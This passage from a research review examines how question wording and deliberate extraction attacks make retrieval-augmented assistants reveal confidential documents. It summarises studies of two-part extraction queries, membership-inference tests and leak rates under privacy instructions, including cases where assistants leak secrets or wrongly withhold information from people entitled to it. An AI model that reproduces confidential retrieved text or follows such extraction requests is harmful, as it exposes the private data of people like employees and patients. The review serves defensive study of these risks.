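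The results from *RARE* are mixed. Its scores, described earlier, range from 0 to 1:

| Model | Changed question, correct passage | Changed passage | Passages from real retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.584 | 0.490 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
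| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.563 | 0.363 | 0.567 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

Within each family, larger models did better when only the question changed. The other two columns show no steady improvement with size. With real retrieval results, GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano. *RARE* attributes such reversals to architecture and training but does not test this explanation.

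The score measures correctness, so even the improvement in the first column may not be a gain in consistency. GPT-4.1's score of 0.645 doesn't mean that rewording changed 35% of its answers, because some of those questions may have been too difficult for it in any wording.

Jang and colleagues found that, with Search-o1 on the multi-step set, typos lowered Llama's score by 3 points and QwQ's by 13. But Llama had answered only 21% of the original questions correctly, so its score had less room to fall. As a share of the starting score, Llama lost 16% and QwQ 21%, which is a smaller difference. When Jang and colleagues compared the meaning of the answers instead of their correctness, QwQ varied less than Llama across the rewordings with Search-o1 but more with DRAGIN. QwQ was also trained to reason and Llama was not, so size is not the only difference between them.

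In *Out of Style*, which included models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently less sensitive to rewording. *FLUKE* found that larger models coped better with surface changes but not with deeper ones. *Out of Style* also found that complete RAG systems were more sensitive than the same kind of models answering without retrieval, which suggests that errors carry over from one step to the next.

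These results are weak evidence about the best models available at the end of 2026. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, QwQ-32B and GPT-4.1 came out in early 2025, and most of the models in *Rethinking Hallucinations* are older still. Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from 2024. Human rewrites lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 14.6% on the multi-step set, but only from 17.0% to 16.0% on SQuAD.

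Newer models are probably steadier, but the tests with damaged words and reordered documents described earlier show that they are not immune.

In a fixed pipeline, a better generator would also not affect the retrieval losses that Perçin and colleagues measured. If Tom's company switched to a stronger language model but kept the same retriever, a query with the same typo would still retrieve the same passages, including Maria's sentence if it was among them.

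## How does wording affect what is disclosed in ordinary use?

The wording of an innocent question can contribute to a leak by causing the system to retrieve a confidential passage and by making the generator more likely to repeat it. The experiments on retrieval and answers make both effects plausible, but very few researchers have tested them with confidential data. The best test of leaks from a RAG system compared two questioning strategies rather than paraphrases, and both strategies revealed secrets about equally often.

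### How the two factors combine

For a leak from the store, the chance is the product given earlier:

P(leak) = P(exposure) × P(leak, given exposure)

Suppose four of Tom's colleagues ask about medical leave in different words on the same day. In a fixed pipeline with repeatable retrieval, each wording retrieves Maria's sentence either every time or never, so wording works like a switch on the first factor. Its effect on the second factor is gradual, because it raises or lowers the generator's chance of repeating the sentence. The result might look like this (the figures are invented):

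| Wording | Does the retriever return Maria's sentence? | Chance that the generator repeats it if it is in the prompt | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long can I stay on medical leave? | No | 5% | 0% |
| Tell me how long I can stay on medical leave. | No | 5% | 0% |
| hey, how long can i be off on medical leave? | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| How long can people stay on medical leave? | Yes | 15% | 15% |

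If all four wordings are equally common, the average chance of a leak is 5%. A tester who measured the factors separately could get a lower figure. Half of the wordings cause an exposure, and if the tester put Maria's sentence into the prompt for all four, the generator would repeat it 7.5% of the time on average. Multiplying the two gives only 3.75%. This is too low because the word "people" both moves the query towards personnel records and makes the generator more likely to answer about them. The formula still holds, but the second factor has to be averaged over only the wordings that caused an exposure, which makes it 10%.

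Nobody in this example wants Maria's data. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case, in which someone asks a medical assistant about common side effects of radiation therapy and the answer includes identifiable details from a patient's file. The formula covers only data in the store. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua, 2026) measures a separate risk, that a RAG system can reveal personal data its model memorised in training.

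### A test with planted secrets

In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) measured both retrieval and leaks. They used a language model to invent four communities with 48 people and almost 32,000 documents, including private messages, group chats, blog posts, purchase records and conversations with an AI assistant. Some documents contained secrets, such as a planned resignation or a surprise party. Each secret had a list of the people allowed to know it, so a program could check whether a disclosure was improper.

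Each person had an assistant that searched their documents and replied to messages in their style. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played someone writing to the assistant and tried to learn the secret. Under the direct strategy, it asked about the secret and persisted if the assistant deflected. Under the indirect strategy, it started with a related subject and steered the conversation toward the secret. For example, it might ask for 1980s music recommendations to learn about a 1980s-themed party. Each conversation lasted up to ten rounds and ended early if the assistant revealed the secret.

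Five models took turns as the assistant. Each ran once with a basic system prompt, which told it to imitate the person, and once with an added instruction to protect the person's secrets. The table shows the percentage of conversations with a leak:

| Assistant's model | Direct, basic prompt | Direct, privacy instruction | Indirect, basic prompt | Indirect, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
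| GPT-5-Nano | 6.13 | 1.38 | 6.52 | 2.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.72 | 0.46 | 13.93 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.33 | 6.84 | 17.79 | 4.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.56 | 10.09 | 23.98 | 5.47 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.58 | 18.13 | 14.19 | 11.71 |
| Published average | 16.31 | 5.43 | 15.28 | 4.80 |

Across both strategies, the published leak rate fell from 15.80% to 5.12% with the privacy instruction. The published averages for direct questioning are lower than the simple means of the five models, which are 17.06% without the instruction and 7.38% with it, perhaps because the models had different numbers of conversations. Using simple means, the overall rate falls from about 16.2% to 6.1%, so the instruction still helps a great deal, but slightly less than the published averages indicate.

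The privacy instruction had almost no effect on retrieval. The retriever returned a document containing a secret in 62.80% of turns with the basic prompt and 62.34% with the privacy instruction. This is expected in a fixed pipeline, where the system prompt reaches only the generator. The improvement came almost entirely from the second factor.

When the other person was allowed to know a secret, the instruction reduced the share of conversations in which the assistant wrongly withheld it from about 36% to 28%, so the assistants weren't simply refusing more often. GPT-5-Nano was an exception, as its rate of wrongful withholding under indirect questioning rose from 24% to 38%.

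Kimi-K2's leak rate under direct questioning rose from 14.58% without the privacy instruction to 18.13% with it, while its rate under indirect questioning fell. If each condition had only a few hundred conversations, chance could easily explain the rise. The rise is probably not due to an inability to recognise secrets. In a separate test, Kimi-K2 correctly sorted all 322 chat excerpts by whether they contained a secret, and the other four models missed at most one secret each. A model that can recognise a secret when asked to look for one may still reveal it in conversation.

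Three other language models judged the conversations by majority vote and were instructed to count a leak only if the assistant revealed the whole secret. A human reviewer agreed with them on 93 of 100 conversations. In the other seven, the assistant had revealed part of the secret or given a strong hint. The leak rates would therefore be higher if answers like "one engineer on your team was off for nine weeks this spring" counted as leaks.

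### What the rates mean for a single question

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reported a retrieval rate of 62.80%, counted per turn, and a leak rate of 15.80%, counted per conversation. Because the units differ, dividing the leak rate by the retrieval rate, which gives about 25%, doesn't yield the probability that a generator reveals a secret it has received.

The correct figure depends on how the exposures are distributed. If each turn had an independent 62.8% chance of exposure, a ten-round conversation would contain about six exposures on average, and practically every conversation would have at least one. A leak rate of 15.8% per conversation would then imply a chance of about 2.7% per exposed turn. With the privacy instruction, that chance would be about 0.8%. The figure of 25% would be right only if the exposures were confined to 63% of the conversations, and even then it would be the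 chance of a leak per conversation, not per answer.

Tom asks one question and stops, so the chance per answer is more relevant to him. But even 2.7% probably overestimates the chance in ordinary use, since the questioner was trying to obtain the secret. The questioner in the indirect conversations was also steering towards the secret, whereas someone who just wanted music recommendations would have left once they had them. These conversations therefore don't quite support Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' conclusion that secrets often come out incidentally.

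### Phrasing or subject matter?

Without a privacy instruction, direct questioning led to leaks in 16.31% of conversations and indirect questioning in 15.28%. The retrieval rates were also close, at about 64% and 62%. The simplest explanation is that both strategies led to the same subject, and the retriever responded to the subject. If so, whether a user asks about medical leave or parking matters much more than how they phrase the question.

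However, the test was not designed to detect effects of phrasing. Each conversation contained up to ten differently worded messages and counted as a leak if any of them succeeded. Two strategies could have the same leak rate even if the exact phrasing determined which message revealed the secret. The system also searched with the whole conversation so far, so the wording of one message probably had less influence on retrieval as the conversation grew. Tom's assistant searches with a single short question, where a change of wording should matter more.

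The choice between a direct and an indirect strategy also seemed to matter more once the assistants had a privacy instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash then leaked in 10.09% of direct conversations and 5.47% of indirect ones, and Kimi-K2 in 18.13% and 11.71%. The two models with the lowest leak rates showed little difference between the strategies. Repeated requests may counteract the instruction in the same way that "give me a real example" cancelled an instruction's effect on the token scores, as described earlier. The effect of a question's wording may therefore depend on what the system prompt contains.

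Who receives a message may also affect what is disclosed. *CI-Work* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated workplace communication and found leak rates of up to 26.66%. The agents leaked significantly more in messages sent up the company hierarchy than down it. If the assistant tells a manager, but not Tom, about Maria's illness, the difference may have nothing to do with how they phrased their questions.

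### Innocent requests to assistants without retrieval

Some studies test assistants outside RAG by putting all the personal data directly into the prompt. The generator always receives the data, so any difference in leaks comes from how often it discloses what it has received, and the results provide no evidence about retrieval.

*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to ordinary use because nobody in its tests tries to obtain anything private. An assistant answers routine messages on a person's behalf, such as a request for their hotel preferences. Its prompt contains 27 statements about the person's background and daily life, plus three records that point to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or debt. The results cover only tasks that the assistant could complete without using those three records.

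Huang and colleagues compared a basic system prompt with one that also told the assistant not to overshare sensitive information and to include only what the recipient needed. They counted a reply as a direct disclosure if it named the sensitive fact or used a synonym. To measure indirect disclosure, they had another model read only the reply and make up to three guesses about the sender. They then subtracted the rate of correct guesses for replies written without the sensitive records, to account for lucky guesses.

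| Model | Direct, basic prompt | Direct, privacy instruction | Guessable, basic prompt | Guessable, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

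The instruction nearly eliminated direct disclosure in three of the models, and the assistants included almost all the information the tasks required. But the replies still contained clues. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might ask for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The recipient had not asked for either detail, and together they suggest the diagnosis.

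These rates are higher than the risk from a single reply because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the fact. The comparison between the two prompts is still fair, since each had five replies.

More reasoning mainly reduced direct disclosure. With the basic prompt, GPT-6.1 Sol named the sensitive fact in 18.1% of cases at low reasoning effort and 4.9% at high effort, while correct first guesses fell only from 42.2% to 35.4%. When the assistant had the privacy instruction, removing the name of the condition from the records lowered correct first guesses only from 21.0% to 20.6%. For example, if the word "depression" were removed from Maria's file, the assistant could still mention weekly therapy appointments.

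### How much the instruction's wording matters

Adding a privacy instruction changes the content of the system prompt, not just its wording. The large effects in these tests therefore show that content matters, but leave open whether two wordings of the same instruction would give different results.

Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, tested how other demands in the prompt affect leaks. They had pairs of models converse without retrieval, each with the memories of a different invented person. The system prompt was either empty, contained a privacy instruction, or emphasised completing the task. The task-focused prompt told the models to share all necessary information but nothing private, yet it raised leaks by an average of 39% compared with the empty prompt. This supports the earlier point that other parts of the system prompt can weaken a confidentiality instruction.

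The privacy instruction's effect varied widely between models. In six-round conversations, it reduced leaks by 43% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 16% for an 8-billion-parameter one, but leaks rose by 4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These relative changes are more reliable than the absolute rates, which differ by a factor of ten between parts of the paper. The reported average reduction of about 61% is also doubtful because the rates behind it don't match those given for the individual models. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), which studied research agents that can reveal private information through their web searches, likewise found that a privacy instruction reduced leaks for one model and made no difference for another.

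In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) compared weaker and stronger instructions to keep the same secret. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to reveal or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. A second model then read two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one that belonged to a given word, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The stronger instruction told the writer to avoid any themes or images associated with the word. The table shows how often the reader chose correctly:

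| Writer | "Don't reveal" | "Actively hide" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

With the weaker instruction, the secret often influenced the story's setting. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. With the stronger instruction, most models wrote stories so far from the secret that the reader usually chose the wrong one. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. This avoidance is also a clue, because someone who reversed the reader's choices for GPT-5.4 would be right 91% of the time.

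The stronger instruction made the secret word harder to name. A reader given up to 20 guesses and no list of options named it for 45 of 210 stories under the weaker instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) also found that stricter wording reduced but did not eliminate the traces of a hidden PIN, although its method requires access to the model's weights.

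Moving the secret from the system prompt to the user's message raised the reader's success rate from 78% to 94% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 87% for Sonnet, but hardly changed it for Opus. Many RAG templates put the retrieved passages in the same message as the question, so the higher rates may apply to them.

These results probably have little bearing on Tom's question. The secrets were single words, and a story gives the writer many choices. The effect disappeared in short jokes, where some models told the same joke whatever the secret was. Most models' essays also showed little of it. The answer "Up to twelve weeks" leaves even less room for a trace of Maria's illness. A leak is a more realistic risk if Tom asks the assistant to draft a long newsletter article about wellbeing at work and the retriever returns her file.

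### Can wording alone cause an accidental leak?

No study seems to have measured leaks across paraphrases of the same innocent question. The nearest comparison is *Beyond Visual Evidence* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about documents with private fields, apparently without retrieval. The type of question affected leaks strongly in one model and hardly at all in another. Questions that explicitly mentioned private information did not consistently cause more leaks than those that didn't. These questions differ in content as well as wording, so this isn't a clean test of phrasing.

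*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the long-term memory of five commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude. Different prompt styles revealed different kinds of stored information, and some health details appeared only with adversarial prompts. The study is weak evidence about accidental leaks because most disclosures were to the account holder, who was entitled to the data.

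The argument that wording can cause a leak therefore combines separate findings. The tests on public questions showed that ordinary typos and paraphrases change which passages a retriever returns. Huang and colleagues found that assistants sometimes disclose sensitive details that nobody requested. Unless these effects cancel out when the data is confidential, some innocent questions must cause a leak in one wording but not in another.

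Any particular leak may well be due to chance rather than wording. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 a person's stored memories and 40 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or an employer. After one run of each task, the model had revealed 9.6% of the person's attributes in a context where they were inappropriate. After five runs of the same prompts, it had revealed 25.1%. Someone who tried five paraphrases once each and compared them with a single run of the original could find a similar increase even if wording had no effect.

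Wording may determine which question triggers the leak, but the leak is possible only because the retriever can return Maria's file to people who aren't allowed to read it.

The generator limits how much harm a change in retrieval can do. In a fixed pipeline, a wording that retrieves Maria's sentence has a higher leak risk than one that doesn't, and the difference is the chance that the generator repeats the sentence. The wording matters a great deal if that chance is 15%, but at 0.1% an unlucky wording will rarely cause a leak, although the exposure still occurs.

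A current model with a privacy instruction may be very unlikely to name the sensitive fact. GPT-6.1 Sol never did so in more than 900 cases. If the cases were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. But in about a quarter of the cases, at least one of its five replies contained enough clues for another model to guess the fact. If such hints count as leaks, an unlucky wording of Tom's question could still considerably increase the risk.

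## What can someone extract by choosing the wording on purpose?

An attacker can word a query to raise both the chance that the retriever returns a confidential passage and the chance that the generator repeats it, the two factors in the leak formula. In tests on systems without defences, 200 such queries were enough to copy hundreds of passages. The amount depends heavily on the combination of wording and language model, so a model that withstands one attack may leak data under another.

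### The two parts of an attack

An extraction attack is a series of queries designed to make a system reveal the contents of its document store. *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides each query into two parts. The first names a subject to steer the retriever towards certain passages, and the second asks the generator to reproduce the text it has received.

Neither part works well alone. If Tom only asks about medical leave, the retriever may return Maria's file, but the assistant will normally answer the question instead of copying the file. If he only asks for the retrieved text, the retriever has no subject to match and returns whatever resembles the request.

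Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, distinguish targeted attacks, which aim at a particular person, document or topic, from untargeted ones, which aim at as much of the store as possible. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, describe both with one objective:

value of an attack = coverage of the wanted passages − λ × coverage of all other passages

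The weight λ sets how much unwanted text counts against the attack. If Tom wants only Maria's file, all other text is unwanted. For a competitor who wants the company's whole store, no passage is unwanted, so the second term disappears. The competitor's queries then have to differ from one another, because retrieving the same passage twice gains nothing.

These attacks only require the attacker to send queries and read the answers, without access to the model or the index. Any employee with access to the assistant can do this.

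### The first measurements

Zeng and colleagues tested two stores, one with 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and one with 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The retriever returned two passages per query, and each attack used 250 queries. Even when the steering part was a random snippet of web text, GPT-3.5 copied at least 20 tokens from the emails in 116 of 250 answers. When the steering part named particular diseases, GPT-3.5 copied from the medical conversations in 183 answers.

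They then kept the steering part the same and changed only the request, using a small Llama 2 model:

| Request added to the query | Medical passages retrieved | Medical excerpts copied | Emails retrieved | Email excerpts copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 442 | 14 | 482 | 35 |
| One word | 434 | 20 | 486 | 24 |
| Short but vague | 392 | 19 | 484 | 25 |
| Short and specific | 332 | 110 | 476 | 54 |
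| Longer and more forceful | 266 | 48 | 439 | 19 |

All the counts exclude duplicates. On the medical conversations, the specific request produced almost eight times as many excerpts as no request, although the retriever returned a quarter fewer passages. Zeng and colleagues suggest that retrieval dropped because the system embeds the whole query, so adding the same long request every time makes the queries' embeddings more alike. A single change of wording can therefore make the model repeat more of what it receives while reducing how much the system retrieves. The forceful request led to fewer retrieved passages and fewer excerpts than the specific one.

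The effect on emails is less certain. With the specific request, what appears to be the same set-up produced between 54 and 82 excerpts across the paper's experiments, or about one and a half times to more than twice the number without a request. For the medical data, the range was 110 to 118, which is narrow enough to make the eightfold increase convincing.

The model also copied text in 12 medical answers and 30 email answers without being asked to. The queries were random snippets rather than real questions, so these rates don't transfer to ordinary use.

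Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, extended the attack to commercial products by testing it on 25 custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions and files added by their makers. As of March 2024, all 25 revealed text from their files within two queries, and 17 did so on the first. A query yielded about 750 words on average.

With 100 queries, Qi and colleagues recovered about 42% of a 77,000-word novel, but only 3% of a Wikipedia collection with 1.57 million words. The smaller percentage still amounted to more text, about 50,000 words compared with 32,000. The novel was the first Harry Potter book, which the model had probably seen in training, so some of its text may have come from the model's memory rather than the retrieval store.

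In their tests on open models, the amount of copied text also depended on how the operator had split the documents. A few long passages led to more copying than many short ones of the same total length, probably because continuing a coherent text is easier for a model than moving on to an unrelated fragment.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

The early results are hard to compare because each study used its own models, documents and number of queries. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran six published attacks under the same conditions, with 200 queries per attack. In two of the attacks, the queries are prepared in advance. In the other four, the next query depends on the system's earlier answers. The study tested six language models on four collections (scientific abstracts, medical articles, financial posts and the Enron emails) and eight more models on the medical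 articles alone.

They measured three rates, which in plainer terms are:

- coverage: the number of different passages retrieved, divided by the most that 200 queries could retrieve
- compliance: the share of queries for which the answer reproduces more than half of at least one retrieved passage
- leakage: the number of different passages reproduced, divided by the most that 200 queries could retrieve

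The table shows results for the Enron emails, in percent, each averaged over three versions of the RAG system. The PoR attack uses keywords to explore the store, while RAG-Thief builds new queries from text it has already obtained.

| Model | PoR coverage | PoR compliance | Coverage × compliance | PoR leakage | RAG-Thief leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.4 | 100 | 88.4 | 88.3 | 44.4 |
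| GPT-5.1 | 85.7 | 99.0 | 84.8 | 83.2 | 3.3 |
| o4-mini | 84.9 | 88.4 | 75.1 | 73.7 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.8 | 87.5 | 77.7 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.2 | 58.5 | 47.5 | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 64.4 |

PoR recovered 88.3% of the attainable passages with Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Coverage was fairly similar for the two models, so most of the difference came from whether the generator complied.

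RAG-Thief recovered 64.4% of the attainable passages from DeepSeek-V3, a model that an operator might choose as safe after seeing only the PoR results. GPT-5.1 shows the opposite pattern, with 83.2% for PoR and 3.3% for RAG-Thief. If an attacker could try all six attacks and keep the best result, leakage would range only from 64% to 88% across the six models. Most of a model's apparent safety in this test therefore comes from a mismatch between the model and one particular wording.

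The 88.3% is a share of the attainable emails, not of the whole store. With five passages per query, 200 queries can retrieve at most 1,000 emails, so 88.3% is about 880 of the 577,401 in the store, or 0.15%. Small stores are more exposed. In a longer run of PoR, apparently on the 3,633 medical articles, coverage rose from 30% after 500 queries to 84% after 6,000. An HR drive with a few thousand passages would be closer to that case, and an attacker who wanted only Maria's file would need far fewer queries.

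Differences of about ten percentage points between attacks may be due to chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran PoR on one model at five temperatures, leakage varied between 39% and 57% with no clear trend. Compliance stayed above 91% throughout. But PoR builds on earlier answers, so a small difference in an early answer can lead it to different parts of the store.

The leakage rate also counts only text that the model reproduces closely. If an answer says that an engineer was off for nine weeks but doesn't copy the sentence from Maria's file, the test may record no leak.

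The main tests used no defences. Filters that look for extraction requests stopped most of the six attacks in their original wording, but Zhang and colleagues found that some differently worded requests still got past them.

### Is leakage the product of the two factors?

Zhang and colleagues report that leakage is close to coverage multiplied by compliance, and the PoR figures in the table fit this. So do the figures for a simpler attack on Gemini 3 Flash, where multiplying 87.4% coverage by 88.5% compliance gives about 77%, and the observed leakage was 72%.

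The rule works less well when the model complies only partly. For an attack on DeepSeek-V3 with the financial posts, the product is 44% but the observed leakage was 23%. In a separate test of Qwen3 32B on the scientific abstracts, the product is 22% and the observed leakage was 6%. The definition of compliance explains much of this. A query counts as a success if the answer reproduces one passage, even if it omits the other four. A more complete version of the rule is:

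leakage ≈ coverage × compliance × share of the retrieved passages reproduced in a successful answer

For Qwen3 32B, the last factor would have to be about 0.27, or between one and two passages out of five. Leakage can also exceed the product when several queries retrieve the same passage, because the model then has several chances to reproduce it. This seems to have happened with Qwen3 8B in one attack on the scientific abstracts, where the product was 15.0% and leakage was 18.8%.

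The product is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it is weaker evidence that the two parts of a query act independently. Like the leak formula used earlier, it multiplies the chance of one step by the chance of the next, so it would be roughly right even if the steering part affected compliance.

Zhang and colleagues ran a better test by pairing every steering method with every request, in 36 combinations, on the scientific abstracts with Qwen3 8B. With PoR's steering method, coverage stayed between 62% and 63% whatever the request, while leakage ranged from 29.8% to 63.2%. Changing only the wording of the request could therefore double the leakage. But compliance with a request also depended on the question that came with it. One request succeeded in 39.5% of queries with one steering method and 77.0% with another. Steering methods and requests are separable enough to study one at a time,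 but an operator can't assume that a request that failed with one kind of question will fail with others.

The RAG system's other components change these rates as well: a query rewriter raised coverage, and a summariser reduced copying.

### Do models that follow instructions better leak more?

An extraction request is an instruction, so a model that follows instructions well might be easier to exploit. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.578 between compliance with the attacks and scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following (p = 0.039).

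This evidence is suggestive but weak. The p-value fits a sample of 13 models, although the paper mentions 14 and lists 15. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.04 to 0.86, so the true relationship could be strong or almost absent. The models are also not independent observations, because seven of the 15 belong to the Qwen family. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 235B have nearly the same IFEval score, but PoR recovered 70% of the attainable emails from the smaller model and 46% from the larger.

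Qi and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the simpler point that a model has to be able to follow instructions before anyone can exploit that ability. They compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to do what a prompt asks. Tuning increased the similarity between the answers and the retrieved text by an average of 66 points on a 100-point scale. The comparison doesn't show that small differences between capable models matter.

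Model size is an even less reliable guide to how much an attacker can extract. In Qi and colleagues' tests, larger Llama 2 models copied more of the retrieved text. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests on medical articles, PoR recovered 50% of the attainable passages from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and only 39% from the 72-billion-parameter version.

There is also reason to expect the correlation to change with the set-up, because a model that follows instructions closely may also obey the operator's instruction to keep passages confidential. Whether it then leaks depends on which instruction it prioritizes, which IFEval scores alone don't measure. The newest models tested, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from late 2025, so the results are somewhat behind the best models available at the end of 2026.

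### Questions that look innocent

An attacker can also leave out the request and collect information through a series of ordinary-looking questions, as IKEA, one of the six attacks, does. In Zhang and colleagues' main results, IKEA recovered between 1.0% and 30.6% of the attainable passages, usually much less than PoR.

These figures are a poor measure of how dangerous innocent-looking questions are. To compare the attacks on equal terms, Zhang and colleagues added an explicit request for the retrieved text to IKEA's questions, so they didn't test it as designed. They also counted copied passages, but an attacker who asks ordinary questions may need only the facts, in the assistant's own words. Tom doesn't need the original sentence if the assistant tells him, over several answers, that an engineer was ill, what the illness was and how long it lasted.

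The PrivacyBench conversations described earlier are more informative because PrivacyBench counted any response that revealed the secret as a leak, regardless of its wording. When the assistant had no privacy instruction, indirect questions drew out the secret almost as often as direct ones.

### Finding out whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, an attacker already knows what a document says and wants only to find out whether the store contains it. Suppose Tom finds a draft of a warning letter to Maria on the office printer. If the assistant's answers suggest that the letter is in the HR store, Tom learns something confidential without extracting any text, because the company probably sent the letter.

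Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tested S2MIA, an attack that tries to determine whether a document is in the retrieval store. The attacker splits a copy of the document into two parts, uses one as the query and compares the answer with the whole document. If the store contains the document, the retriever will probably return it, and the answer should resemble it more closely. The attack also measures how predictable the answer was to the language model. A simple classifier, trained on documents known to be in or out of the store, combines the two measurements.

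The study changed one factor at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC for each factor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What changed | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Set of questions and answers in the store | 0.577 | 0.895 |
| Size of the store | 0.472 | 0.690 |
| Language model | 0.519 | 0.677 |
| Share of tested documents that were in the store | 0.656 | 0.799 |
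| Embedding model | 0.650 | 0.734 |
| Prompt style | 0.570 | 0.624 |
| Nothing (the same baseline in six experiments) | 0.620 | 0.690 |

Prompt style had the smallest effect. The plain query scored 0.620, two structured templates scored 0.624 and 0.616, and a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 0.570. Makhlouf and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds text to the answer, which makes it less similar to the document. But even that drop may be due to chance. The unchanged baseline varied by 0.070 between experiments, more than the scores varied between prompt styles, and the study reports no confidence intervals.

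A second measure, which focuses on how well the attack identifies documents that are in the store, gives a slightly different result. The structured templates scored 0.68 on it, compared with 0.57 for the plain query, and no baseline run came close to 0.68. Structured wording may therefore help a little, but the contents of the store matter much more.

What the query asks also seems to matter more than its style. Makhlouf and colleagues tested another attack that blanks out words in a known document and asks the system to fill them in. Its AUROC was around 0.99 in most settings. A system that has the document can look up the missing words, so correct answers are a much clearer sign that it has the document than a general resemblance would be.

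In the same study, wording had a larger effect on attempts to extract personal data that models had memorised in training. Three prompt styles recovered between 114 and 413 real email addresses from one model in 5,000 attempts. That data was not in a document store, so the figures don't apply directly to RAG. In one reference test, only 27 of 1,632 strings that looked like email addresses were real ones from the training data. If an assistant gives Tom a colleague's private phone number, the number may be invented.

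### Prompt sensitivity as a clue

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DCMI*, use prompt sensitivity itself to detect membership. They ask the system a yes-or-no question about a document, then ask a slightly altered version and compare the two answers:

signal = P("yes" to the original question) − P("yes" to the altered question)

The subtraction deals with a problem in earlier attacks. A store usually contains other documents on the same subject as the target document, and these can make the system answer "yes" even if the target is missing. Gao and colleagues found that these related documents support the original and altered questions about equally, so their influence largely cancels out. An exact match supports the original question much more strongly than the altered one.

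In Tom's case, the probabilities might be 0.80 and 0.45 if Maria's warning letter is in the store, a difference of 0.35 (the figures are invented). If only similar letters are in the store, they might be 0.50 and 0.48, a difference of 0.02.

With a Flan-T5 model as the generator, the attack had an AUROC of 0.974 and classified 94% of documents correctly. The attacker in that test had access to the model's output probabilities and a sample of the store's documents, which an ordinary user would not have. On two real RAG platforms, Dify and MaxKB, the success rate was at most 74%, which is probably too low to be confident about a single letter.

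The attacker may not need the exact text. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) tested systems that retrieve worked examples to guide the model. They assumed that the attacker had only a paraphrase of the example. In many cases, their two attacks withstood the paraphrasing better than three earlier ones. If the same holds for ordinary document stores, Tom might be able to check whether the letter was in the store even if he remembered only roughly what it said.

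## What do disclosures from deployed products show?

None of six flaws made public in Microsoft's Copilot assistants in 2025 and 2026 depended on a slight rewording of a user's question. Hidden instructions or crafted links caused four of them, and a faulty filter caused one. In the sixth, the user's request determined whether the audit log recorded that Copilot had used a file. This is only weak evidence that wording is harmless, because a leak caused by wording would be hard to notice and even harder to prove.

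Five of the flaws were in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail, files and chats and is built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The sixth was in the consumer version. Because all six were in one vendor's products, they don't show whether other companies' assistants are safer.

| Flaw | Cause | What Copilot could disclose | Who could have received it |
|---|---|---|---|
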